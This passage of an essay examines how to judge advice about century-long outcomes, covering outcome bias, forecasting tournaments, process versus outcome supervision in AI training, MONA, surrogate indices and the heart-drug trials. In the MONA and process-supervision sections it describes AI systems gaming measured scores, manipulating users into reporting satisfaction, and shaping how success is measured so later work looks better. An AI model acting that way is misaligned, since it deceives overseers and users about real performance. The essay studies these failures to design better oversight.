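In a later experiment, 111 students read about a classmate who twice chose which of two decks to draw a card from, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. Some students read that the classmate drew a black card from the unknown deck, switched to the ordinary one, and lost again. Others read that the classmate drew a red card from the unknown deck, switched anyway, and won again. The loser had reasoned better, because a black card is a reason to leave an unknown deck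 and a red card is a reason to stay. But of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and only 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

These were small groups of students, but the main finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a large difference. The difference was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said results should not count.

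Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. People can also learn about probabilities from the results of a series of similar decisions, which is how Brier's rain forecasters could improve. Neither use of results applies here, because the adviser's memo sets out its evidence and the ministry will run the programme only once.

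Outcome bias is also a problem when developers show a judge a simulated century before the judge scores a memo. If the simulation happens to end in collapse, the judge will probably mark the memo down even if it recommended the best available bet. Showing the average outcome of many simulated centuries should help.

### A tournament that graded the reasoning

Researchers used a forecasting tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency in 2014 and 2015, to test whether grading people on their reasoning makes them more accurate. About 1,850 people took part over ten months and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Everyone outside a comparison group took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting habits and was then randomly assigned to be graded on accuracy, reasoning, or both equally.

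Half of the reasoning grade was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on ratings from trained forecasters, who read the written explanations without seeing the probabilities. The researchers then averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages. The Brier scores below use the modern scale, which gives values half as large as the scale the researchers used.

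| Graded on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 10.6% |

People graded on their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations but made somewhat worse forecasts. Their explanations were not especially misleading, since about 85% of the changes readers made were in the right direction, whichever group wrote the explanation. Raters found their explanations more useful largely because they were longer and used more of the recommended concepts.

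The differences in accuracy were modest, and smaller for individual forecasters than for group averages. They were larger on questions that opened later in the season, which suggests that forecasters graded on accuracy learned something from their results that the guidelines had missed. Better guidelines might have closed the gap. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes two opposite errors in changing conditions: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. An adviser graded on a checklist seems more likely to make the first error.

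When no results are available, the tournament is weaker evidence against grading reasoning. The ministry's adviser has no results to learn from, while the people who did best in the tournament had dozens. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate.

### Marking the steps in mathematics

Developers face the same choice when they train AI systems. They can reward a system for its final result (outcome supervision) or for the quality of each step, whatever the result (process supervision).

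Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12, so outcome-based feedback treats its solution as fully correct.

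The models got about the same share of answers wrong under both methods, 23.5% when trained on final answers alone and 22.3% when trained to imitate worked solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% from the answer-trained model contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% from the model trained on worked solutions. These two figures are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The best system, which also used a second model to choose among 96 attempts, reduced this share to 3.4%.

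A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that marking steps could also produce more right answers. Working at OpenAI with harder, competition-style problems, they collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps and used them to train a reward model. The model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution, so a ten-step solution with a 98% chance at each step scores 0.82. For each of 500 test problems, the researchers took the highest-scoring of many attempts, and 78.2% of these were correct.

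On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the same reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which might explain part of the nine-point gain, but marking the steps also did better in a smaller experiment with identical solutions.

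Those models are long out of date, but how people labelled the steps matters more here, because both teams used known answers at every stage. Uesato's annotators had a correct worked solution beside them when they marked the first major mistake. Lightman's labellers could see the correct final answer, and most of the solutions they received looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, so the researchers knew that each of these contained an error. Both teams also used known answers to measure whether marking the steps had helped.

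Uesato and colleagues expect good steps and good results to go together more closely in mathematics than in other fields, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They point out that elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for example when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### Do steps need marks of their own?

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether a system can learn the same things from final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this need not take vastly more data. Many researchers had thought it would be much harder, since a single score for a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

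They consider a learner with records of past attempts, each with only a total score, who uses the totals to work out what each step was worth. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average score of some way of behaving $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the learner's estimate. Up to a constant factor, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

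$H$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $n$ is the number of recorded attempts. $C$ is large if $\pi$ often leads to situations and actions that are rare in the records, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of scoring rules the learner considers. If the attempts become twice as long and $C$ stays the same, the learner needs eight times as many recorded attempts for the same guarantee. That is a substantial increase, but under earlier analyses the number needed could grow exponentially with the length of the attempts.

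The guarantee requires that the records cover the situations that matter, that the true scoring rule be among those the learner considers, and that the learner see the total score of every attempt. For the effect of pandemic programmes on the year 2100, $n$ is zero, so the bound is infinite and the theorem gives the ministry's developers no guarantee.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer who can check final results can calculate suitable marks for the steps. A step's mark is how much it raises the expected final score above what the system would have achieved by continuing as usual. A developer can estimate this by finishing the solution many times from each point and counting the successes. Some of what people call process supervision is therefore outcome supervision spread over the steps, and it is unavailable when there are no outcomes to count.

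Outcome supervision is still widely used where results arrive quickly. The forecasting models trained on news events in 2026, for example, were not graded on their reasoning. Xu's warning about models that learn to rationalise a single outcome is an argument for judging the reasoning as well as the result. Nobody in this dispute proposes doing without known answers altogether.

### Rewarding a step for its promise

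Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, come closer to what the ministry needs, because their method deliberately keeps later results out of training. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later:

$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\right].$$

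MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}.$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what happens next. Suppose funding the monitoring programme has an immediate reward of −1 and the overseer thinks it will bring 20 points over the century. The total reward for funding is then 19, and it stays at 19 even if a judge later scores the rest of the century at 50 points or −5. In ordinary training, that later score would also be credited to the decision to fund.

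When later scores count, a system can gain from an early step that makes its later work look better than it is. An AI adviser that worked for the ministry for years and helped decide how the ministry measures success would have chances to take such steps. MONA is meant to remove the incentive. Under MONA, such a step earns nothing extra unless the overseer already considers it useful, so the overseer doesn't have to notice the trick.

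Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings, two with language models doing two-step tasks and one with a simple grid game. Ordinary training led to higher measured scores through behaviour the designers did not want. In the programming setting, models trained with MONA had lower measured scores but wrote programs that worked better. The method worked without very accurate foresight from the overseer. But when the researchers based approval on what happened after another model finished the task, the unwanted behaviour came back.

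They therefore object to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues used with their shopping chatbots. I think the two methods mostly suit different problems. A persuasive memo can fool a judge in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not help with that. MONA would be more useful for a system that acts for the ministry over many years, although the system would still have an incentive to impress the overseer at each step.

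The method also tends to miss good strategies that overseers don't understand. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained on their approval would probably never have learned it. If the best protection against pandemics looks pointless to every current expert, a system trained with MONA is unlikely to propose it. The system could explain its idea before the overseer decides, but then it might learn to write explanations that only sound good. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to need it.

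This approach is attractive for advice about 2100 because developers can compute $r_i^A$ today. They can also put substantial resources into it, since Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from a prediction market or an entire research project. But the ministry would still be relying on the overseer's opinion of the future, and would need a way to tell whether that opinion is any good.

### A checklist for the pandemic memo

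Suppose the ministry lists what it wants from the adviser's reasoning. A sensible list would cover the memo's sources, its base rates, the causal steps from the programme to a safer century, the alternatives, and what would change the adviser's mind.

| Item | What a reviewer can check today | What only looks checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whether each study exists and found what the memo reports | Whether studies of ordinary outbreaks apply to one that could end civilisation |
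| Base rates | How often laboratories have reported accidental infections | Which past events resemble a catastrophe that has never happened |
| Causal steps | Whether the arithmetic is right and how fast the programme spots a virus | How often a severe outbreak would end civilisation, and how often a warning would prevent it |
| Alternatives | Whether the memo compares the programme with spending the money on vaccines or laboratory safety | Which option would do most for the century, and whether the memo has left out a better one |
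| What would change the conclusion | Whether the memo names a test result that would make the adviser withdraw the advice | Whether any result due in the next decade bears on the claim about collapse |

The checks in the first column are well worth doing. A reviewer may find that the memo cites a trial that does not exist, or claims that the programme detects viruses within five days when the pilot took twenty. The reviewer can also check, without any data, whether the memo's probabilities contradict one another.

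Suppose the memo gets its 0.1 percentage points from the same assumptions as the pandemic simulator: two releases a century, one in 200 of them ending civilisation, and early warning stopping one in ten of those disasters. Records of laboratory accidents give evidence for the first number, and drills give evidence for part of the third, but nothing comparable exists for the second. The benefit would be a full percentage point if the second number were one in 20, and 0.01 points if it were one in 2,000. Three advisers could each use a different one of these three figures, write equally careful memos and earn the same marks, although their conclusions would differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

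We can't get the number from history either. No pandemic has ended civilisation in about 50 centuries of written records. The chance of that would have been about 61% if the risk were 1% per century, and about 95% if it were 0.1%. This is only slight evidence for the lower figure, and it comes mostly from centuries when no laboratory could engineer a virus.

A ministry that uses the checklist carelessly could make the memo worse. If reviewers give marks for a base rate and a number at each causal step, an adviser who writes "one in 200, by analogy with past epidemics" will score higher than one who writes that nobody knows. An AI system trained on those marks would learn to supply an analogy every time. The marking scheme should give an honest "unknown" at least as many marks as an invented figure, and count a range whose top is a hundred times its bottom as a finding.

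### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 30% of claims like the adviser's are true, and that 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones would pass the checklist. A claim that passes then has a 46% chance of being true:

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.4}\approx0.46.$$

If 80% of the false claims would pass too, a pass leaves the chance that a claim is true at 30%. So the checklist's value depends on how much more often true claims pass than false ones.

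In mathematics, researchers can measure how well judging the reasoning predicts the result by marking the steps in a set of solutions and comparing those marks with the known answers. The forecasting tournament's organisers could do something similar, because they had three years of results to show which habits went with accuracy. Even so, the people they graded on reasoning forecast slightly worse than the people they graded on accuracy.

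Nobody has measured either pass rate for claims about the next century, because nobody has a collection of such claims with known answers. Reviewers may agree about which memos are well reasoned, but that agreement could come from shared training or taste. I think this is the decisive objection to treating good reasoning as a full replacement for a good result.

A failed check is easier to interpret. If the memo's main study does not exist, the ministry has lost a reason to believe the conclusion, no matter how long the outcome would take to arrive. The conclusion could still be true, just as Uesato's models sometimes reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning. But the ministry should not pay for a programme based on an argument it knows is flawed.

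### Habits learned at short range

A defender of the checklist can reply that people who check sources, look for base rates and consider alternatives make better forecasts about next month, and that it would be odd if these habits became useless for forecasts about 2100. Lightman's reward model offers some support, since its advantage carried over from mathematics to fresh exams in physics and chemistry. In Uesato's experiments, though, the type of supervision made no visible difference on harder problems from another collection, where all the models got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong.

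I think the reply is right about habits that catch errors. Misquoting a study or dropping a factor of ten is a mistake whether the forecast is for next year or the next century, and an adviser who makes fewer such mistakes is slightly more likely to be right about the century.

The case for judging reasoning instead of results is less convincing for habits that help a forecaster choose a number. The tournament rewarded frequent revision, which works when relevant news keeps arriving, but very little news this year will bear on whether one release in 200 ends civilisation. Assuming that things will stay as they are also has a good short-range record. Applied to the ministry's question, however, that assumption gives a risk of zero with or without the programme, so every programme of this kind would look worthless.

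People with the right habits may also disagree. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, forecasters' short-range accuracy was not correlated with their views of the long-run risks, so the ministry would still get a wide range of estimates if it chose advisers with proven habits.

Researchers could test part of the reply without waiting for 2100. The participants in that tournament wrote down their reasons, and more of their forecasts can be scored in 2030. Reviewers could use the ministry's checklist to mark those reasons now, before anyone knows the answers. In 2030 they could see whether the people with higher marks had been more accurate, and whether their advantage was smaller after eight years than after three. If the advantage had vanished by then, the ministry would have good reason to distrust the checklist for 2100. If it had held steady, the ministry would have evidence for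 eight years and would have to assume that the advantage lasts for the other 70.

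## Can early indicators stand in for distant results?

Within a year or two, the ministry would know how many days its monitoring programme takes to spot a new virus. Officials could then use detection time as a surrogate for the distant result. Cancer researchers do the same when they judge a treatment by whether tumours shrink, because comparing survival would take years longer. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such a substitution gives the right answer, and have tested it in cases where the long-term results eventually became known.

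### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome. Their method, first circulated in a 2019 working paper, needs two sets of data. Older records show the early measurements $S$ and the late outcome $Y$, but not who received the treatment. A recent experiment shows $S$ and who received the treatment ($W=1$) or did not ($W=0$), but $Y$ is not yet known.

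Step one uses the older records to learn which late outcome usually follows each early measurement:

$$h(s)=E[Y\mid S=s].$$

Step two applies $h$ to everyone in the experiment and compares the averages:

$$\hat\tau=\text{average of } h(S) \text{ among the treated}-\text{average of } h(S) \text{ among the untreated}.$$

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether monitoring stops local outbreaks from becoming large epidemics within a year, but doesn't want to wait that long to find out. In its old records, 10% of the outbreaks that cities spotted within a week became large, compared with 30% of those they spotted later. (These figures are made up.) The ministry then picks cities at random for monitoring and records how quickly they spot outbreaks.

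| | Spotted within a week | Spotted later | Predicted share that become large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored cities | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% |
| Other cities | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% |

The index puts the benefit at 8 percentage points, months before anyone could count the epidemics.

### What has to be true

This estimate is correct only under three assumptions. Below, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", $X$ stands for facts known beforehand, such as a city's size, and $G$ shows whether a case comes from the old data or the experiment. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the potential outcomes with and without treatment, as in Holland's definition of a causal effect, and $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ are the corresponding early measurements.

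| Assumption | In symbols | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | $W\perp (Y(0),Y(1),S(0),S(1))\mid X$, in the experiment | The choice of cities has nothing to do with how they would have fared anyway |
| Surrogacy | $W\perp Y\mid S,X$, in the experiment | Among outbreaks spotted equally fast, those in monitored cities are as likely to become large as those elsewhere |
| Comparability | $G\perp Y\mid S,X$ | An outbreak spotted within a week is as likely to become large now as it was in the old records |

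Choosing the cities by lottery ensures unconfoundedness. Surrogacy is much harder to guarantee, because it requires that monitoring affect epidemics only through detection time. Suppose monitored cities pay for the programme by closing hospital wards, and this adds 12 percentage points to the chance that any outbreak becomes large, however early they detect it. The true share of outbreaks that become large is then 26% in monitored cities and 22% elsewhere. Monitoring has raised that share by 4 points, but the index still shows an improvement of 8 points.

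Nobody could discover this from the early data, because detection times are the same whether or not the wards close. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in the two data sets the method uses. They also show that if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, a researcher who drops surrogacy can't rule out an effect of any size in either direction.

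Surrogacy can fail even if monitoring has no side effects. Rich cities may spot outbreaks sooner and also have better hospitals, so part of the 20-point gap in the old records may come from the hospitals. If early detection accounts for only 5 of the 20 points, monitoring prevents 2 large epidemics per hundred outbreaks, a quarter of what the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the risk of this kind of overestimate in predictions of how long customers stay with an online service. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a correction that uses other measurements as stand-ins for the hidden cause. When they tested it on Job Corps, an American training programme, it recovered the experiment's result, while the standard index was biased.

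Measuring more early indicators also helps. Athey and colleagues describe an online advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for sales. A misleading advertisement gets plenty of clicks but sells nothing, and the advertiser will probably notice if she also records how long visitors stay on the website. Similarly, a ministry that tracked hospital wards as well as detection time might have caught the harm, provided its old records showed what happens when wards close.

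### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Cardiologists encountered a bypassing effect in the 1980s. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. A causal link was plausible because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, such beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

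The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727. Only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each to the active drug or a placebo. So the surrogate had already improved in every patient who took a drug. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch, a medical digest, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes a follow-up trial of a third drug, which also ended early because more patients were dying on the drug.

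An index based on extra beats would have predicted fewer deaths. Much of the harm came from the events the drugs were supposed to prevent. Among patients on the two drugs, 33 died of arrhythmia or had a nonfatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. The drugs apparently suppressed one kind of irregular rhythm but provoked a deadlier kind that counting extra beats would not have revealed.

Researchers can overlook such a result even when the deaths are in their own data. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a six-week trial of another drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. Nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The researchers still concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic, and severe arrhythmias were rarer on the drug at week six. They found them in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could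 still examine and in 13 of the 34 on placebo. But those figures leave out the patients who had died. If researchers measure an indicator only in survivors, it may improve simply because the worst cases have died. A survey of pandemic readiness in 2090 would have the same fault, because it could cover only governments that still existed.

Philosophers disagree about what the heart drug case shows. Howick treats it as evidence that doctors should trust trials over reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case doesn't settle which kind of evidence is better. The ministry has no century-long trial to consult, so it will have to reason about mechanisms whoever is right. Holman's argument gives it a reason to ask who benefits if officials believe in a particular mechanism.

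### Eighteen months of data, nine years of results

Surrogates can also work well. In the late 1980s, researchers ran a randomised trial of Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find jobs. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance alone produces.)

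Athey and colleagues tested whether anyone could have known this sooner. They set aside Riverside's later results and estimated $h$ from 13,725 people in the Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego trials, without using data on who had received the programme there. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters after the trial began. The table compares the index with simply assuming that the early effect on employment will last. Both columns are in percentage points, and the true effect is 6.4.

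| Quarters of data | Early effect assumed to last | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Six quarters of data were enough to produce an estimate very close to the true result. The simpler method's early estimates were far too high, because the programme got people into work quickly and the control group then partly caught up. That method needed more than 25 quarters of data to get within two standard errors of the true result.

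The index was also more precise than the full nine-year comparison, because it excludes later changes in people's lives that are unrelated to the programme. The paper's summary gives a 35% reduction in standard error, but the figures reported for six quarters, 0.6 points for the index against 1.2 for the full comparison, suggest a reduction of about half.

This result is impressive, but the task was easier than it looks. The outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the six already observed. Those six contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index had to predict only the remaining 70% of the effect. The old records also came from the same state and years, and many of the people in them had been through a version of the same programme.

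Because Athey and colleagues had the hidden results, they could test the assumptions. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of data, since being in the programme made no detectable difference to later employment among people with the same early record. Comparability failed because people in Riverside did slightly but clearly worse than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimate was still good, which is encouraging, but nobody could have known that in advance. If surrogacy is not assumed, the same data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

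Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of surrogates that have matched long-run results in earlier studies. If six quarters of employment data predict the long-run effects of many training programmes, an official can reasonably rely on six quarters of data to judge a new programme. Researchers could add a surrogate to the library only after they had long-run results to check it against.

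### Nine trials in poorer countries

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials with results 5 to 20 years after treatment. The trials included cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy for depressed pregnant women in Pakistan. Early effects were sometimes a poor guide to later ones. The Pakistani therapy cut depression by 39 percentage points after one year but only 5 after seven. The benefits of a programme for very poor households in India grew for seven years and then held steady.

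For each trial, they hid the late outcome, learned $h$ from the control group, and compared the surrogate estimate with the real long-run effect. All ten versions of the method they tried gave estimates that were too low on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the average estimate was about half of that or less. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. Going by the average trend across the trials, a true effect of 0.30 would have been estimated at about 0.09.

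Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons why predictions based on early indicators can underestimate long-run effects. Some benefits reach people by routes that nobody measured. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income through schooling, which the researchers recorded, and through social skills, which they didn't. Prediction methods also keep their predictions close to the average, which shrinks the predicted gap between treated and untreated people.

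They conclude that a surrogate estimate may be a reasonable lower bound on the true benefit. This holds if the unmeasured routes mostly help, as they seem to have done in these trials. The heart drugs killed people through an unmeasured route, so an estimate based on extra beats would not have been a lower bound. Past data can also make estimates too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that early success often attracts further investment, and the index then includes the results of that investment in the value of the early success. If cities that spotted outbreaks quickly later got more health funding, an estimate based on the ministry's old records would overstate the value of quick detection.

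The bias also varied widely. In the version that Bernard and colleagues studied most closely, it averaged −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the biases follow a normal curve and don't depend on the size of the effect, a treatment with the average true benefit would appear harmful about a quarter of the time, even in a very large study. The surrogate estimates' standard errors averaged only 52% of those in the real long-run comparisons. A minister who saw only the surrogate estimate would therefore get a narrow range of likely effects, often centred on the wrong number.

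The errors did not clearly grow with the gap between the early measurements and the outcome. Absolute bias rose by a little under 0.01 standard deviations for each extra year, which could easily be chance. In an earlier paper with almost the same title, Bernard found that the method worked well over 5 years and poorly over 10 for a schooling programme in Colombia, because fewer early measurements were available for the longer forecast. These results don't support a guess about how well the method would work over 75 years. The nine trials are also probably a favourable sample, since the programmes researchers return to after a decade are mostly ones that worked well at first.

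The most important finding for the ministry is that choosing surrogates that made $h$ better at predicting individuals' late outcomes did not detectably improve the index's estimate of the treatment's effect. A child's family wealth may predict her adult income very accurately, but it does not show what deworming did for her. An indicator with an excellent record of predicting which countries do well could be just as useless for judging a programme.

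### Companies with thousands of experiments

Online companies have more experience with surrogates than anyone else, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year and usually want to decide within weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects seldom point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months 95% of the time.

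In two exceptions, Facebook kept experiments going long enough to see the early results reverse. It removed some measures of content quality, such as those that penalise clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, the time they spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, the option that looked better early on annoyed people in the long run.

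The specialists agreed that nobody can validate a surrogate index without at least some long experiments. Most also thought that an index works only for the kind of change it was built on, so one built on notifications could badly mislead a team working on search rankings. A surrogate may also fail once people try to raise it, as judges' scores do. If users who return after a week tend to stay for months, a team can send everyone a reminder on day seven and increase the number who return without increasing the number who stay.

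Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both surrogacy and comparability failed in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. To address this, they treat each past experiment, rather than each customer, as one case. They look for past experiments whose effects over the first 20 days resembled those of the new one, and use those experiments' results by day 55 to predict the new experiment's effect. The prediction can then account for side effects that bypass the early measurements, as long as similar side effects occurred in the past experiments. The method requires a large stock of experiments that the company has already run to the end.

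The programme's length causes a further problem, because the standard index suits treatments that stop. Once a job course ends, researchers can ask what its early results lead to. The ministry's programme would have to run for 75 years, and what it does in 2060 can't affect the detection times of 2028. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, handle continuing treatments by predicting each period from the one before. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users, this removed about 60% of the bias of simpler forecasts. The method requires the relation between one period and the next to stay much the same, which is plausible for a few months of an app but much less so for decades of virology and politics.

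### Records that would have to reach 2300

All of these studies had old data for step one. To estimate how today's actions affect the year 2300, we would need data on a group of societies for which researchers recorded today's indicators, such as detection time by genetic sequencing, and then recorded the outcomes nearly three centuries later. No such data exist, so we can't estimate $h$ or carry out step two.

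A historian might use older records as a substitute. Venice and Milan had health boards that watched for plague in the fifteenth century. The historian could compare their later fortunes with those of cities that had no such boards. Comparability would then require the link between early warning and survival to be the same for plague in Venice as for an engineered virus in a world with air travel.

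She would also get an absurd answer to the ministry's question from her data. Civilisation has survived every recorded outbreak, whether people detected it early or late. If $Y$ is 1 when an outbreak ends civilisation and 0 otherwise, then $Y=0$ in every row, and the best-fitting $h(s)$ is zero for every detection time. Using the index, she would therefore estimate that no monitoring programme, past or future, has any effect on the risk.

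She could try splitting the prediction into links:

$$P(\text{collapse}\mid s)=\sum_m P(m\mid s)\,P(\text{collapse}\mid m),$$

where $s$ is detection time and $m$ is how severe the resulting pandemic is. (This assumes that detection time affects collapse only through severity, which is surrogacy again.) Records of influenza and other outbreaks tell her something about the first factor, at least for ordinary viruses. The second factor has no positive cases. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, and European civilisation carried on. Whatever number she writes for a pandemic twice as deadly comes from her own judgement, like the "one in 200" in the adviser's memo.

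Even a perfect archive would have to be enormous. Suppose the programme turned every slow-detecting world into a fast-detecting one, and this lowered the risk from 1.0% to 0.9%. To learn from past cases that $h$ differs by 0.1 percentage points between slow and fast worlds, researchers would need about 148,000 observed centuries of each kind, the same number as for a direct check. Surrogates save time by using old data that already include long-run outcomes, so they can't help where nobody has observed those outcomes.

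### Indicators for the pandemic programme

People who run or fund such programmes choose indicators by argument instead of estimating $h$. Three common candidate indicators for the ministry are how fast the programme detects a virus, whether countries comply with treaties on dangerous research, and whether the monitoring agency survives.

| Indicator | How it could make the century safer | How it could look good without doing so |
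|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Officials contain an outbreak while few people are infected | Officials ignore the warning, or the virus spreads too fast for it to matter |
| Treaty compliance | Fewer laboratories handle the most dangerous viruses | Inspectors see only the laboratories that governments declare |
| Survival of the agency | People who know how to run the monitoring are still there in 2080 | The agency keeps its name and budget, but its skills decay |

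Detection time is the indicator most likely to lie on the causal path from the programme to a safer century, because officials can't respond to an outbreak they don't know about. The ministry could use unannounced drills to test separately whether officials respond once they know.

Treaty compliance would be an early indicator on the causal path to the long-run result if officials could observe it. But they can observe only reported compliance, which may be quite different. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. An index that counted treaty members would have recorded its joining as progress.

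The agency's survival is more likely to mislead, because stable, wealthy countries tend both to keep their agencies and to cope well with emergencies. Countries with long-lived health agencies might therefore have low death tolls even if the agencies achieved nothing. One way to test an indicator is to imagine changing it alone. A law against ever closing the agency would guarantee its survival, but would make the country safer only if the agency still did something useful that would otherwise have stopped. By contrast, almost any real improvement in how early viruses are detected gives officials more time to act.

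It is still not enough for an indicator to lie on the causal path. Doctors had good reason to believe that extra heartbeats lay on the path to sudden death, and the drugs did reduce them, but the doctors had no way to see what else the drugs were doing. For the monitoring programme, the ministry can list and measure some possible side effects. It could check whether cities with monitoring spend less on vaccines, whether frequent false alarms make the public ignore warnings, and whether published virus sequences help someone who wants to build a weapon. The first two effects would show up within a few years, but the third might not show up until somebody used the sequences.

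Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that the programme will speed up detection, and a 20% chance that faster detection would make the century safer. If the programme can help in no other way, the adviser's claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. A pilot that shows no improvement in detection time brings this close to zero, which is a good reason to run one before spending more. A successful pilot doubles it to 20%, but repeating the pilot in a hundred more cities would not raise it further. Successful drills could raise it somewhat by showing that officials act on warnings in time, but the ministry has no experiment that could test whether containing an outbreak had prevented the end of civilisation.

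## What can consistency tests catch?

An adviser's figures can contradict one another, and the ministry can find this out without a pilot or any data. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains why this is useful. Even when nobody can tell whether any single answer is right, it may be clear that several answers cannot all be right. At least one must then be wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

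In one example, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess so much better than any person that no one can directly check its estimates of who is winning. They rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions that had no pawns and in which neither side could castle, so the changes made no difference to the game. In 0.6% of these positions, the program's estimate changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), so even an amateur can tell that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

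### Three figures that cannot all be right

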